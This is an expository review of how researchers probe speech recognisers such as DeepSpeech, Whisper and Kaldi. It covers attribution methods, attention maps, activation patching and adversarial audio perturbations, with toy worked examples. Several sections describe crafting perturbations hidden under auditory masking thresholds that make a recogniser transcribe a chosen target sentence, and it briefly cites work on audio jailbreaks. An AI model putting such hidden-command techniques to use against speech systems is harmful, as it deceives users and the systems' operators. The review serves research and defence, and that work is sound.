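A sound placed before the speech, such as one that makes Whisper output an empty transcript, delays everything after it, so the original recording needs an equally long silence at the start to line up with the altered one. In an encoder-decoder model, the two runs also stop being comparable once the decoder writes different tokens. Experimenters can avoid this by giving the decoder the same text in both runs and comparing its response at the next token.

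When Abdullah and colleagues applied this measure to the 13 layers of Deep Speech 2, the change shrank in the recurrent layers. But a smaller change in the activations can still have a large effect on the output. In the toy layer, whose answer is "yes" when h2 − h1 exceeds 0.9, two changes to the input (2, 1, 3) give:

| Added to the input | Relative change in the input | Relative change in h1 and h2 | h2 − h1 | Output |
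|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, −0.1) | 3.8% | 2.8% | 1 becomes 0.8 | changes to "no" |
| (1, 0, 1) | 38% | 28% | stays at 1 | stays "yes" |

The change that flips the network's answer shrinks as it passes through the layer and is a tenth the size of the change that does not alter the answer. A change's effect on the answer depends on whether it points in a direction that later layers use.

Comparing perturbed recordings with other people's recordings, instead of with their own originals, causes further problems. In *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) compared each recording's activations with those of several hundred clean recordings and scored how many units were unusually active. One layer of DeepSpeech separated perturbed from clean recordings with an area under the curve of 0.973 on Common Voice and 0.982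 on LibriSpeech, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer of Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, reached 0.755.

Another layer of DeepSpeech gave 0.038 on LibriSpeech. That is as far from guessing as the best result, but in the wrong direction, because the clean recording looked more unusual than the perturbed one about 96 per cent of the time. The choice of recordings may explain this. Akinwande and colleagues perturbed recordings from the first 200 in the test set and compared against the first 800, which therefore included the originals. The clean recordings came from the next 200. In a layer that the perturbation hardly affects, a perturbed copy would look familiar because its original was in the comparison set. The score also ignores units that are less active than usual, so a layer in which activity fell would look normal. Subtracting each original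 from its perturbed copy would avoid both problems.

### Three ways to assign credit

An attribution method works backwards from an output and scores how much each number in the input contributed to it. Markert and colleagues adapted three such methods to DeepSpeech:

- A saliency map takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input and ignores its sign.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit's share goes to the units below in proportion to what they fed into it.
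- A Shapley value is the average change in the output when an input's real value replaces a background value, over all combinations of real and background values for the other inputs.

For the toy input (2, 1, 3), where h2 − h1 is 1, the methods give these scores:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| saliency | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| relevance propagation | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Shapley values, background (2, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

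All three results are correct. Saliency measures how strongly a small change would affect the score, relevance propagation divides up the score, and Shapley values divide up the difference between that score and the background's score. With a background of (0, 0, 0), the Shapley values would be −2, 0 and 3, the same as the relevance scores.

Markert and colleagues applied all three methods to 360 ordinary recordings from Common Voice. For each frame, they scored the 494 numbers in DeepSpeech's 19-frame window by their contribution to the predicted letter. Relevance propagation attributed most of the prediction to the ten lowest cepstral coefficients. Saliency gave higher scores to the lowest coefficients and some of the highest than to those from about the fifth to the twentieth. Shapley values were spread evenly over the coefficients but differed clearly between frames with letters and frames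 with only a space.

Markert and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to differences between the methods. Relevance propagation, unlike saliency, takes account of the size of the input, and their Shapley values used a background made from the median of frames with letters. However, both gradient-based methods found that frames from about the middle of the window to a few places later had more influence than the first eight, possibly because the recurrent layer already carries information about the past.

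The researchers prefer relevance propagation because it is fast and detailed. They could not measure whether it is more accurate, since nobody generally knows which features of a recording should matter. Which coefficients appear important in DeepSpeech therefore depends on the method used.

Perturbed recordings gave larger attributions than ordinary ones. The gradient-based methods showed the greatest increase for the highest coefficients, while Shapley values increased mainly in the first frames, where an ordinary recording is silent but a perturbation is already present. Markert and colleagues call the differences clear and suggest using them to detect perturbations, but give no detection rates.

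The gradients may be larger because DeepSpeech's output probability is lower, even if it used the same features. Markert and colleagues define the output as a probability, which responds less to a change in the input as it approaches 1. In a choice between two letters, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.24 at p = 0.6. A quiet perturbation that only just produces its target letter could therefore raise saliency about 24-fold without any other change in the network. Comparing perturbed and ordinary frames with the same output probability would remove this effect.

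### Can the attributions be trusted?

Annotated speech partly substitutes for the missing ground truth. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used the phoneme boundaries that experts had marked in TIMIT. They silenced random segments of a recording, noted whether a given phoneme still appeared in the output, and fitted a linear model that gave each segment an importance score. They then checked whether the most important segment was where the speaker had said the phoneme.

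The method identified the correct segment for 40 per cent of phonemes when it could silence any part of the sentence, and for 49 per cent when it silenced only segments within a sliding window. This rose to 86 per cent when it used the window with equal 70-millisecond pieces instead of the experts' segments. A random ranking got at most 3 per cent right. Some of the improvement with equal pieces came from an easier test. Wu and colleagues explain that nearly 40 per cent of the experts' segments overlapped more than one piece, and choosing any of these pieces counted as correct.

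The annotations also mark where a phoneme is, not which sounds the network used to recognise it. If a network recognised a "t" by its effect on the next vowel, a faithful attribution would point to the vowel and fail the test. A narrow window makes such failures less likely because it excludes distant sounds from the start. But altering one moment of speech can change transcribed words far from it.

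Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested instead whether attributions are repeatable. They fine-tuned the same pretrained wav2vec 2.0 network with nine random seeds to identify a speaker, the speaker's gender, or the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99 per cent on every task. For every pair of networks, the researchers compared the fifth of the inputs with the highest attribution scores, which would overlap by about 20 per cent by chance. The most consistent method was integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from silence to the recording, but even its overlap stayed below 50 per cent on most tasks. Agreement was high only when the researchers silenced whole words and the task was to recognise a command, which depends on particular words.

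Shen and colleagues assume that the nine networks rely on much the same features. If they don't, a faithful method should give different results for different networks. Perturbations made for one small digit recogniser often failed on another, even when both were trained with identical settings. The wav2vec 2.0 networks probably had more in common, because they started from the same pretrained weights. Applying a method twice to one network, with a little noise added the second time, would test the method without this assumption.

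Neither study used adversarial perturbations, but their results are a reason to be cautious about DeepSpeech's attributions, especially those for single coefficients in single frames.

### What attention maps leave out

Attention weights are easier to obtain, because a transformer computes them anyway. In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention assigns a weight to each encoded moment of sound each time the decoder produces a token. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compares these weights with a method that masks parts of the spectrogram and measures how the probabilities for the next token change. It concludes that cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance.

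Part of the gap arises because the encoder mixes sounds from different moments. A decoder that gives a high weight to the encoding at two seconds may be using speech from one second. To exclude this mixing, Papi and colleagues also masked the encoder's output directly. Cross-attention then captured between 52 and 75 per cent of the relevance at best. They measured agreement by correlation, so these figures are not shares of the sound that mattered.

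*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) compares attention for a clean recording and its perturbed copy in Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound as well as text. Attention changed more in the middle and upper layers than in the lower ones. The changes clustered near the edges of the audio, at the start of the target text, and at a few positions that the model relied on heavily. The comparison covers only one pair of recordings, and it averages over all the attention heads in each layer, which can hide changes if one head's weight on a moment of the audio rises while another's falls. It also does not show whether the changes in attention caused the wrong output.

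In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) searched for changes to video soundtracks that would alter the attention weights or activations in chosen layers of VideoLLaMA2, a model that answers questions about videos. Perturbations that increased attention to sound in layers 1 to 10 made 39.75 per cent of correct answers wrong, compared with 2.04 per cent for layers 19 to 28. Perturbations that changed the activations in the same layers made 32.85 and 2.62 per cent wrong, respectively. The lower layers were better targets for this search, but each perturbation enters through the waveform and can affect every layer, so the wrong answers may not have arisen in the targeted layers.

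Perturbations found by searching on Whisper did about as much damage as random noise with only a tiny fraction of the energy. Hussain and colleagues also tested Whisper large-v2 and concluded that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of a perturbation, but their searches used the video model and apparently not Whisper. Their conclusion therefore applies to perturbations made on other models, not to Whisper's sensitivity in general.

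### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching tests whether a difference inside the network between a recording and its altered copy causes the difference in the output.

1. Play the original and save the activations at a chosen place, such as a few frames of one layer or a single attention head. Note the log-probability of the original word.
2. Play the altered copy and note the log-probability of the same word.
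3. Play the altered copy again, but overwrite the activations at the chosen place with the saved ones. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Note the new log-probability and compute

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered).

Suppose the word has a log-probability of −0.2 for the original, −4.2 for the altered copy and −1.2 after patching. Recovery is then (−1.2 + 4.2) / (−0.2 + 4.2) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it restored the original log-probability.

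Recovery depends on the scale used to compute it. The same three values correspond to probabilities of about 0.82, 0.015 and 0.30, which give a recovery of only 0.36. At a probability of 0.30, another word may still be more likely than the original, in which case the transcript would be as wrong as before, despite a recovery of 0.75.

If everything after a layer depends on that layer alone, patching the whole layer is uninformative. Recovery will always be 1, because sounds with identical activations at such a layer match at all later ones, so useful patches are partial. In the toy layer, the original activations are 3 and 4, and adding (0.1, 0, −0.1) to the input changes them to 3.1 and 3.9. Restoring either one alone brings the difference from 0.8 back to 0.9, a recovery of 0.5. Both activations therefore contribute to the error, but the answer stays "no" until both are restored, because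 "yes" requires a difference of more than 0.9.

Experimenters can also patch activations from the altered run into the original one to test whether a change at one place is enough to produce the error. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026), which applies patching to an audio language model, recommends first copying activations onto themselves to confirm that nothing changes. It also warns that patching one layer cannot test effects that build up over several.

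### Repetitions and expected words in Whisper

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) used patching, but not adversarial perturbations, to study two kinds of error in Whisper large-v3. In the first experiment, they chose 102 Japanese and English recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself, sometimes hundreds of times. They either replaced the output of one part of the decoder with its output for a clean recording or set it to zero.

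Patching the cross-attention in layer 23 resolved 76 per cent of the cases, and patching it in layer 18 resolved another 13 per cent. Changing a single cross-attention head in layer 18, one of 640 in the decoder, reduced repetition by 78.1 per cent. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward parts had no measurable effect.

Changing cross-attention stopped the repetitions, which is good evidence that they depend on it but weaker evidence that they begin there, because interrupting a loop at any point can stop it. Ending a repetition does not guarantee a correct transcript. Testing the selected head on new recordings would show whether it is as important for them as it was for the 102 recordings used to find it.

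The other experiment concerned words that fit the context better than what the speaker said. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. For these sentences, they blended the activations of a component with those produced by white noise:

patched = (1 − α) · original + α · noise,

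where α sets the strength of the blend. Here the "original" run is the one with the error, and the noise serves to disrupt it, not to supply the right answer. Such patches recovered the spoken word in 136 of the 153 sentences. Patches in the encoder worked for 130 and patches in the decoder for 126.

Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder does more than represent sound, and that the preference for expected words begins partly there. It is hard to assign the preference to either part, because at least 120 of the sentences responded to a patch in the encoder and also to one in the decoder. The words that create the expectation, such as "white", also pass through the encoder, so noise that blurred them would weaken the expectation even if only the decoder had formed it. When "rice" scores only slightly higher than "lice", many kinds of disturbance could reverse the decision. Applying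 the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often such disturbance alone changes a word.

The encoder contains information about meaning. Glazer and colleagues trained linear classifiers on its activations to distinguish pairs of word categories, such as fruit and clothing. In the last layer, accuracy averaged 85.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other classifiers identified the speaker's gender with 94.6 per cent accuracy and which of four accents the speaker had with 97 per cent. Whisper's transcripts state neither gender nor accent, so information can be easy to read from a layer without having any known effect on the transcribed words.

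In a test focused on non-speech sounds that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words, a classifier trained on Whisper's decoder activations perfectly separated speech from other sounds in layers 10 to 28. This suggests that the decoder contained the information to tell them apart even though its output was wrong. However, the classifier used the last token, after the decoder had written its text, so it may have recognised the invented text rather than the sound.

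Glazer and colleagues also skipped the encoder's upper layers and passed an earlier layer's activations straight to the decoder. With activations from layer 26, the decoder transcribed a sentence that began "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27 onwards, it often got stuck repeating itself, and this stopped only in the last two layers. Perturbed speech can similarly make Whisper invent fluent text or repeat itself. A perturbation may therefore make the final encoding resemble an earlier layer's output, but nobody appears to have compared the two directly. The decoder never received such early activations in training, so these errors may also be an artifact of the method.

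### Editing single units and directions

Other experiments amplify or remove activity instead of copying it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Side Neuron Identification and Amplification for Acoustic Perception in Large Audio-Language Models*, looked for units in the audio encoder that respond to the qualities of a voice. They gave each unit the score

s_i = max over t of a_i(t, recording) − max over t of a_i(t, noise),

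where a_i is the unit's activation at frame t and the noise has the same length and roughly the same loudness as the recording. They then multiplied the activations of the 50 to 200 highest-scoring units by 12 or 16.

The models had to identify qualities of a voice that contradicted the words, such as anger in a voice saying that the speaker felt calm. Amplifying selected units raised accuracy from 13.1 to 38.8 per cent in Audio Flamingo 3, from 7.6 to 29.0 in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 21.2 to 30.9 in Kimi-Audio. In Audio Flamingo 3, amplifying the same number of random units gave 13.2 per cent and amplifying a whole layer gave 12.4, so the improvement depended on which units were amplified.

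Whether the units improved the models' perception of voices is less certain. Guessing would score 27.5 per cent on this test, and the unedited models scored less because they usually followed the words. An edit that only garbled the words would therefore also raise the score. Garbling cannot fully explain the result for Audio Flamingo 3, which ended well above chance, but it may account for much of the gain in the other two models. Multiplying an activation by 16 also pushes a unit far outside its usual range, where it may have a different effect from its normal one.

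*Why Can't They Remember?* (2026) combines classifiers with patching in audio language models that lose track of sounds from earlier in a conversation. The experimenters found the layer where a classifier could best read the missing information, then copied activations from successful runs into failed ones. Copying them into the same layer, or up to four layers higher, corrected many failures. Copying them eight layers lower raised accuracy by at most 7 points, which the paper takes as confirmation that the information sits in the middle and upper layers. However, the copied activations always came from the classifier's best layer, so they may have been in the wrong form for a lower layer to use, even if that layer normally contains the information.

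Two methods edit Whisper's activations to stop it inventing text for sounds that contain no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) averages the encoder's activations separately for sounds that produce invented text and sounds that do not, then adds the difference between the two averages to new activations. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) removes certain directions from the decoder's activations, but only when Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is high. If such an edit stops the invented text, this shows that the direction influences the output, but not that the same direction produces the errors caused by a perturbation.

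### The missing test with perturbed speech

A layer can contain information about a sound, change when the sound changes, and cause the output to change. These are separate claims, and the evidence for them comes from different inputs:

| Claim about a layer | How to test it | Altered speech in recognisers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contains the information | train a classifier on its activations | traces of perturbations in DeepSpeech and Lingvo, but no direct test for the original words | accent, gender and word category in Whisper, with ordinary or synthetic speech |
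| It changes with the alteration | subtract the activations of a pair | Deep Speech 2, with parts of the speech removed | attention in Qwen2-Audio, for one adversarial pair |
| It causes the output | patch or edit its activations | no published test found | repetitions and expected words in Whisper; perception of voices in audio language models |

*SPIRIT* (2025) copies clean activations into runs on perturbed speech, but to defend speech language models rather than to explain how a recogniser makes an error. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) identifies small sets of connections in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 that are enough for tasks such as classifying vowels. These connections would be natural places to patch, although the experiments used them for classification, not transcription.

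Whisper would suit a direct test because quiet perturbations that change its transcripts are easy to find. Experimenters could give the decoder the correct text up to the first wrong word, then restore the encoder's activations from the unaltered audio only in the frames where the speaker said the mistranscribed word. If this usually recovered the correct word, the perturbation would have acted mainly by damaging that word's encoding. If restoring the same number of frames elsewhere worked better, the error would depend more on how the perturbation had changed the context.

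## How probing with sound differs from probing with images or text

Speech researchers took most of these methods from work on images, where a network usually receives a picture and outputs one label. As an input, sound resembles an image because air pressure and brightness can both change by very small amounts. The output is closer to text, since a transcript is a string of words whose number and timing the network has to determine. Both facts affect how an experimenter limits the change to a recording, searches for it and interprets the result.

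### What counts as a small change

An image file typically stores brightness in 256 levels, and researchers limit how much a perturbation may change any pixel. Qin and colleagues point out that image perturbations can work even when they are smaller than one level. The same kind of limit on a waveform allows faint noise throughout the recording, which people may notice most in the pauses.

Whether a listener hears an added sound depends on what else is playing. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. Suppose a vowel has a strong resonance at 700 hertz, so that a sound at 800 hertz must reach 40 decibels to be heard. A listener would miss a 35-decibel perturbation at 800 hertz during the vowel but hear it in the silence afterward. MP3 compression uses masking to discard parts of a recording that people would not hear.

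Qin and colleagues turned masking into a limit for the search. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 readings and looked for maskers in each, meaning peaks in the spectrum that would be audible in silence and are the strongest in their neighbourhood. Each masker raises the threshold around it, and together they give a masking threshold θ(k) for every frequency k. The penalty on a perturbation is

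(1/K) Σ_k max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the perturbation's level in decibels and K is the number of frequencies. With thresholds of 40, 30 and 10 decibels and a perturbation at 35, 33 and 12, the excesses are 0, 3 and 2, and the penalty is about 1.7. At the first frequency, the perturbation could grow by another 5 decibels at no cost.

The search worked poorly when it included this penalty from the start. Qin and colleagues first found a perturbation with an ordinary limit on its largest reading, then removed that limit and moved the perturbation towards the masking threshold. The recogniser Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as exactly the chosen sentence, but transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings without error.

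Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, measured what masking costs the search. They used Kaldi, a recogniser in which a network scores the speech sounds in each frame and a separate statistical model assembles them into words. They took their thresholds from MP3 compression and varied how far the perturbation could exceed them. After 500 steps on speech recordings, they obtained these results:

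| Permitted excess over the threshold | Word error rate against the target | Average audible excess | Signal-to-noise ratio, successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| no threshold used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

Stricter thresholds made the target much harder to reach, though more steps helped. In a separate test with up to 5,000 steps, even the strictest setting failed on at most nine of 100 pairs of recording and target. Some of the perturbation remained audible at that setting, partly because a change at one frequency spills over into neighbouring frequencies. In the last two rows, the perturbations became less audible by the researchers' measure but had more energy.

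Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, found a much larger discrepancy. They replaced a penalty on energy with a penalty on audible excess, and the mean signal-to-noise ratio fell from 22.7 to 7.1 decibels. The masked perturbations thus had roughly 37 times as much energy. Listeners nevertheless called them clean more often, as they also did in the study by Qin and colleagues, who used Carlini and Wagner's method for comparison:

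| Listeners' judgement | Unaltered recording | Perturbation limited by size | Perturbation limited by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| no noise (Qin and colleagues) | 81% | 34% | 77% |
| identical to the original (Qin and colleagues) | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| clean (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 82% | 14% | 36% |
| identical to the original (Ettenhofer and colleagues) | 90% | 0% | 44% |

Masking did not make the perturbations inaudible in either study. When Qin and colleagues played listeners an altered recording and its original, they picked the original as more natural 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The four-point difference in the first row was not statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a difference of that size. The 77 usable listeners were spread over three experiments, so each percentage is probably based on fewer than 200 judgements.

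Percentages from separate listening studies are also hard to compare. Qin and colleagues ran a second study with louder perturbations, designed to survive playback in a simulated room, and the share of people who heard noise in unaltered recordings fell from 19 to 6 per cent. They suggest that obvious distortion in some samples made the clean ones easier to recognise.

Later work still relies on masking thresholds. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) lets perturbations exceed them by up to 40 decibels. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) describes sounds below the threshold as imperceptible "in principle", and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes them as imperceptible in theory. These thresholds are predictions from a model of hearing, and only a listening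 test can confirm them.

A perturbation can reveal a misplaced sensitivity even if it is audible, as long as people still hear the original words. Schönherr and colleagues tested whether they do with 22 listeners, whose transcriptions had a word error rate of 12.59 per cent for the original recordings and 12.61 per cent for the altered ones. The listeners made errors on both because none were native English speakers and the texts came from the *Wall Street Journal*. When the researchers played the perturbation alone, nobody recognised any speech in it.

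Text has no counterpart to a barely audible change, because it is made of discrete symbols. An experimenter can repeatedly halve the strength of an added sound to find where the transcript changes, but there is no word halfway between "no" and "some". Replacing "no" with "some" in "the patient has no fever" reverses the meaning, whereas replacing "film" with "movie" usually changes it very little. The number of altered words is therefore a poor measure of the size of the change, and a reader has to judge whether the meaning is the same.

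### What the search passes through

An image network usually receives the pixel values themselves, apart from a fixed rescaling, so its gradient applies directly to the picture. In many speech recognisers, the gradient also has to pass through the computation of the spectrogram. Schönherr and colleagues worked out the slope of each step. Fading the edges of a frame and taking the Fourier transform only multiply and add by fixed numbers, so their slopes are constant. The transform gives two numbers, a and b, for each frequency, and the next steps combine them into log(a² + b²). The slope for a is

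2a / (a² + b²).

If b is 0, the slope is 0.02 when a is 100 and 2 when a is 1, so the same small change affects the logarithm a hundred times as much in a quiet part of the spectrum as in a loud one. But masking allows changes mainly close to loud components. This conflict may be one reason the thresholds made the search so much harder, though the experiment did not test this separately.

Combining a and b also discards the phase, the position of each tone within its cycle. Schönherr and colleagues treat phase as irrelevant to speech recognition. Marafioti, Holighaus and Majdak (2021) note in *Time-Frequency Phase Retrieval for Audio* that people are at least somewhat sensitive to it. Overlapping frames preserve much of the phase indirectly, because each reading contributes to several frames.

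An experimenter could avoid the gradient through these steps by altering the spectrogram and converting it to sound afterwards. The altered table may then correspond to no real waveform. Take the three readings 2, 1 and 3, and two frames that share the middle one, (2, 1) and (1, 3). For such short frames, the Fourier transform gives the sum and the difference of the readings:

| | Sum, frame 1 | Difference, frame 1 | Sum, frame 2 | Difference, frame 2 |
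|---|---|---|---|---|
| original, ignoring signs | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| after changing one number | 3.2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| after conversion to sound and back | 3.15 | 1.05 | 4.05 | 1.95 |

In the second row, the shared reading must have a size of 1.1 or 2.1 to fit the first frame and 1 or 3 to fit the second, so no waveform can produce all four numbers. A simple conversion that keeps the original signs averages 1.1 and 1, giving readings of 2.1, 1.05 and 3. The third row shows their spectrogram. The experimenter changed one number by 0.2, but all four numbers the network receives have changed.

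The same problem occurs at full size. Whisper divides one second of sound, which is 16,000 readings, into about 100 overlapping frames of 400 readings each, so their Fourier transforms contain about 40,000 numbers in total. Real recordings fill only a 16,000-dimensional part of that 40,000-dimensional space. *Consistent ICA* (2020) presents the general form of this argument. *Audio Inpainting in Time-Frequency Domain with Phase-Aware Prior* (2026) explains that many tables convert to the same signal, but only one of them is that signal's spectrogram.

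If the phase is missing, the software also has to estimate it. The widely used Griffin-Lim algorithm starts with a guess, converts the table to sound, and computes the spectrogram of the result. It keeps the new phases, restores the intended strengths, and repeats. Marafioti and colleagues compared a faster version of this algorithm with two other methods on speech, piano music and electronic music. Quality improved when frames overlapped more, but each method worked well with different settings. Some features of a synthesised sound can therefore come from the conversion. Mel spectrograms are harder to convert, because Whisper's table has only about 8,000 numbers for those 16,000 readings and many sounds share nearly the same table.

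Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, argue that converting altered features back into a waveform can do more damage than the perturbation itself. They add that the smallest change to the features may not be a small change to the waveform, or vice versa. They therefore altered the waveform directly, as image researchers alter pixels. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) raises the related question of whether a change too small to see in a spectrogram might still be audible in the sound rebuilt from it.

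Framing can also mislead an experimenter, because a perturbation may work only when the frames fall at particular points in the recording. If a recording begins 5 milliseconds later, a listener hears the same speech, but the frames cut it at different points. Ettenhofer and colleagues warn that a search can adapt to one alignment of the frames, and they shift the recording by random amounts during the search to prevent this. An experimenter can also use such a shift to test a perturbation. If the transcript returns to normal, the perturbation depended on where the frames fell.

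Most of these complications come from the spectrogram, not sound itself. wav2vec 2.0 takes the raw waveform, so a search can change its input as directly as it could change an image's pixels. The limit on audibility still applies because it depends on the human listener.

The search is harder with text because a small step from one token may not reach another. A network converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers it learned for that token, and the gradient applies to these numbers. Suppose "light" has the embedding (1, 0), its nearest neighbour "lamp" has (0.8, 0.5), and the gradient points toward a higher second number. A small step leads to (1, 0.1), which belongs to no token. Rounding to the nearest token gives "light" again, which undoes the step. Getting to "lamp" requires a jump of 0.54, and the gradient may not predict the effect of a change that large.

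An altered embedding is like an inconsistent spectrogram in that the network can process it although no ordinary input would produce it. Rounding is a bigger problem with text, because it may cancel the change completely. Experimenters can instead replace tokens in the sentence with other real tokens. In a sentence of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token and nearly 500 billion ways to replace two. Experimenters can use the gradient to choose promising replacements, but they still have to run the network on each candidate to see its effect.

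### Which part of the input produced which word

With an image classifier, an experimenter can ask which pixels raised the score for "dog". A transcript has no single such score, and nothing in a recording marks where one word ends and the next begins. CTC models merge repeated symbols and allow many timings for the same text, while encoder-decoder models do not have to tie a word to a particular frame.

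The timing of the target sounds affects how well the search works. Kaldi's network needs a target for every frame, so Schönherr and colleagues had to decide when each sound of the chosen sentence should occur. They first divided the recording equally among the sounds and allowed changes to exceed the masking threshold by up to 20 decibels. The word error rate against the target was 64.3 per cent. With the same network and sentence, they then used forced alignment, which finds the timing that best fits the existing recording. The error rate fell to 36.4 per cent, and the average audible excess fell from 7.0 to 5.5 decibels. An image label has no timing to adjust, so this source of variation is absent when comparing how easily two image labels can be produced.

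The search was most accurate when the target had about four speech sounds per second or fewer, and it made more errors as that number rose. A sentence that is hard to produce in a recording may simply be too long for it.

The words of a transcript can also influence one another. Suppose a decoder gives "on" a probability of 0.9 after "turn the light", but only 0.4 after "burn the light". Changing the first consonant could turn "turn" into "burn" and lower the probability of "on" by 0.5, even though the sound of "on" is intact. An attribution method would then correctly show that the first consonant affected the last word. Fixing the earlier text as "turn the light" removes this effect through the decoder and leaves only the effect through the encoded sound. Either measurement is legitimate, depending on whether the experimenter wants to include the influence of earlier words.

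Networks that translate or summarise text have the same difficulty with their output, because each token they produce also depends on the earlier ones. Their input is easier to handle, because a word such as "kitchen" can be removed exactly from a written sentence. To remove it from a recording, someone must decide where the word begins and ends, and the neighbouring sounds may still contain traces of it. This difference follows from how speech and writing work, and it does not show how much less accurate an attribution for speech will be.

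Giving a whole recording a single label avoids these problems, but the gradient can then be close to zero for the early part of the recording. Gong and Poellabauer found this in a network that judged how somebody speaks instead of transcribing the words. It had recurrent layers and gave its answer at the end. The gradient was close to zero for the first 60,000 readings, nearly four seconds at 16,000 readings a second, so a search would have altered only the later part of the recording. To avoid this, they replaced the recurrent layers with convolutional ones.

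Their mathematical explanation is less convincing than the measured gradient. They argue that the gradient must vanish over a long recording because each step back in time multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1. The slope of the unit's output function does lie in that range, but the factor also includes the recurrent weights, which can make it larger than 1, so the gradient will not necessarily vanish.

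### Looking at a picture and listening to a sound

In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, Krug and Stober (2018) tried to apply image methods to a convolutional network that predicted letters from spectrograms. They chose a design close to an image classifier so that the methods would need few changes. Each predicted letter could depend on 206 successive frames, each with 128 frequency bands.

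Krug and Stober first used activation maximisation on units that responded strongly to the letter "a". In the first two layers, the results contained readable patterns, such as energy moving towards higher frequencies. The results for the eighth layer and for the output did not look like spectrograms at all. They note that image networks have the same problem, but argue that a viewer can more easily spot something familiar in an unnatural picture than in an unnatural spectrogram.

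Two attribution methods were also hard to interpret. In one example, relevance propagation marked only two small regions for an "a", and neither matched the formants that a phonetician would expect. Sensitivity marked a much wider area. The network may have relied on the marked regions, or the methods may have failed, and the spectrogram does not show which.

Krug and Stober therefore combined many examples instead of explaining one. Their method, normalised averaging of aligned inputs, takes every stretch of spectrogram for which the network predicted a given letter, centres each on the moment that an attribution method marks as most influential, and averages them. It then subtracts the average for all letters to remove features common to speech in general, such as greater energy at low frequencies. Their later activation profiles apply much the same procedure to activations.

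The result for "a" had two bands of energy, near 700 and 2,700 hertz, and the result for "t" had a brief burst across all frequencies. Neither pattern appeared without the alignment. Using relevance propagation as the guide blurred the bands for "a" in time and removed the burst for "t", whereas using sensitivity preserved both. The centre did not always fall on the letter, since the pattern for "a" lay slightly to the right, but a constant error like this does not harm an average.

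The pictures are readable partly because they are averages of real speech. Any accurate recogniser would select mostly recordings of "a" and so produce similar bands, whatever cues it used. Krug and Stober note that the network need not use both formants just because both appear. The network's contribution is clearer in the timing, because its gradients must have peaked at a fairly constant distance from each letter's sound for the alignment to bring out the patterns.

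Krug repeats in the abstract of *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* that highlighted features are intuitive in images but much harder to interpret in speech. This is plausible, but neither paper tested it by asking people to interpret both. The judgement also depends on who is looking, because a phonetician can read formants in a spectrogram that mean nothing to most people.

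Playing the result as sound removes the need for that training, and Krug and Stober recommend it for future work. But listening takes longer than looking. Comparing 20 pairs of ten-second recordings takes almost seven minutes without replays, while a page of 20 image pairs can be scanned in seconds. Listeners' performance can also change during a study. In Qin and colleagues' study, listeners became about 3 per cent better at detecting perturbations in the second half. If a spectrogram has to be converted to a waveform for listening, the conversion may also add or remove the cue being studied.

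### Findings common to images and sound

Despite these differences, several results hold for both images and sound. Small changes found by search disrupt a network far more than random noise of the same size, maximising a deep unit's activation without further constraints tends to produce something unnatural, and people fail to recognise metamers of late layers. Because these results also occur with images, they cannot be a side effect of spectrograms or transcripts alone. There is less evidence for text, although Qin and colleagues include reading comprehension among the tasks for which researchers have found adversarial inputs.

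Targeted perturbations made for one older speech recogniser rarely worked on another, while those made for one image classifier often worked on others. The gap is smaller with newer, self-supervised speech networks, so it probably had more to do with the networks than with sound.

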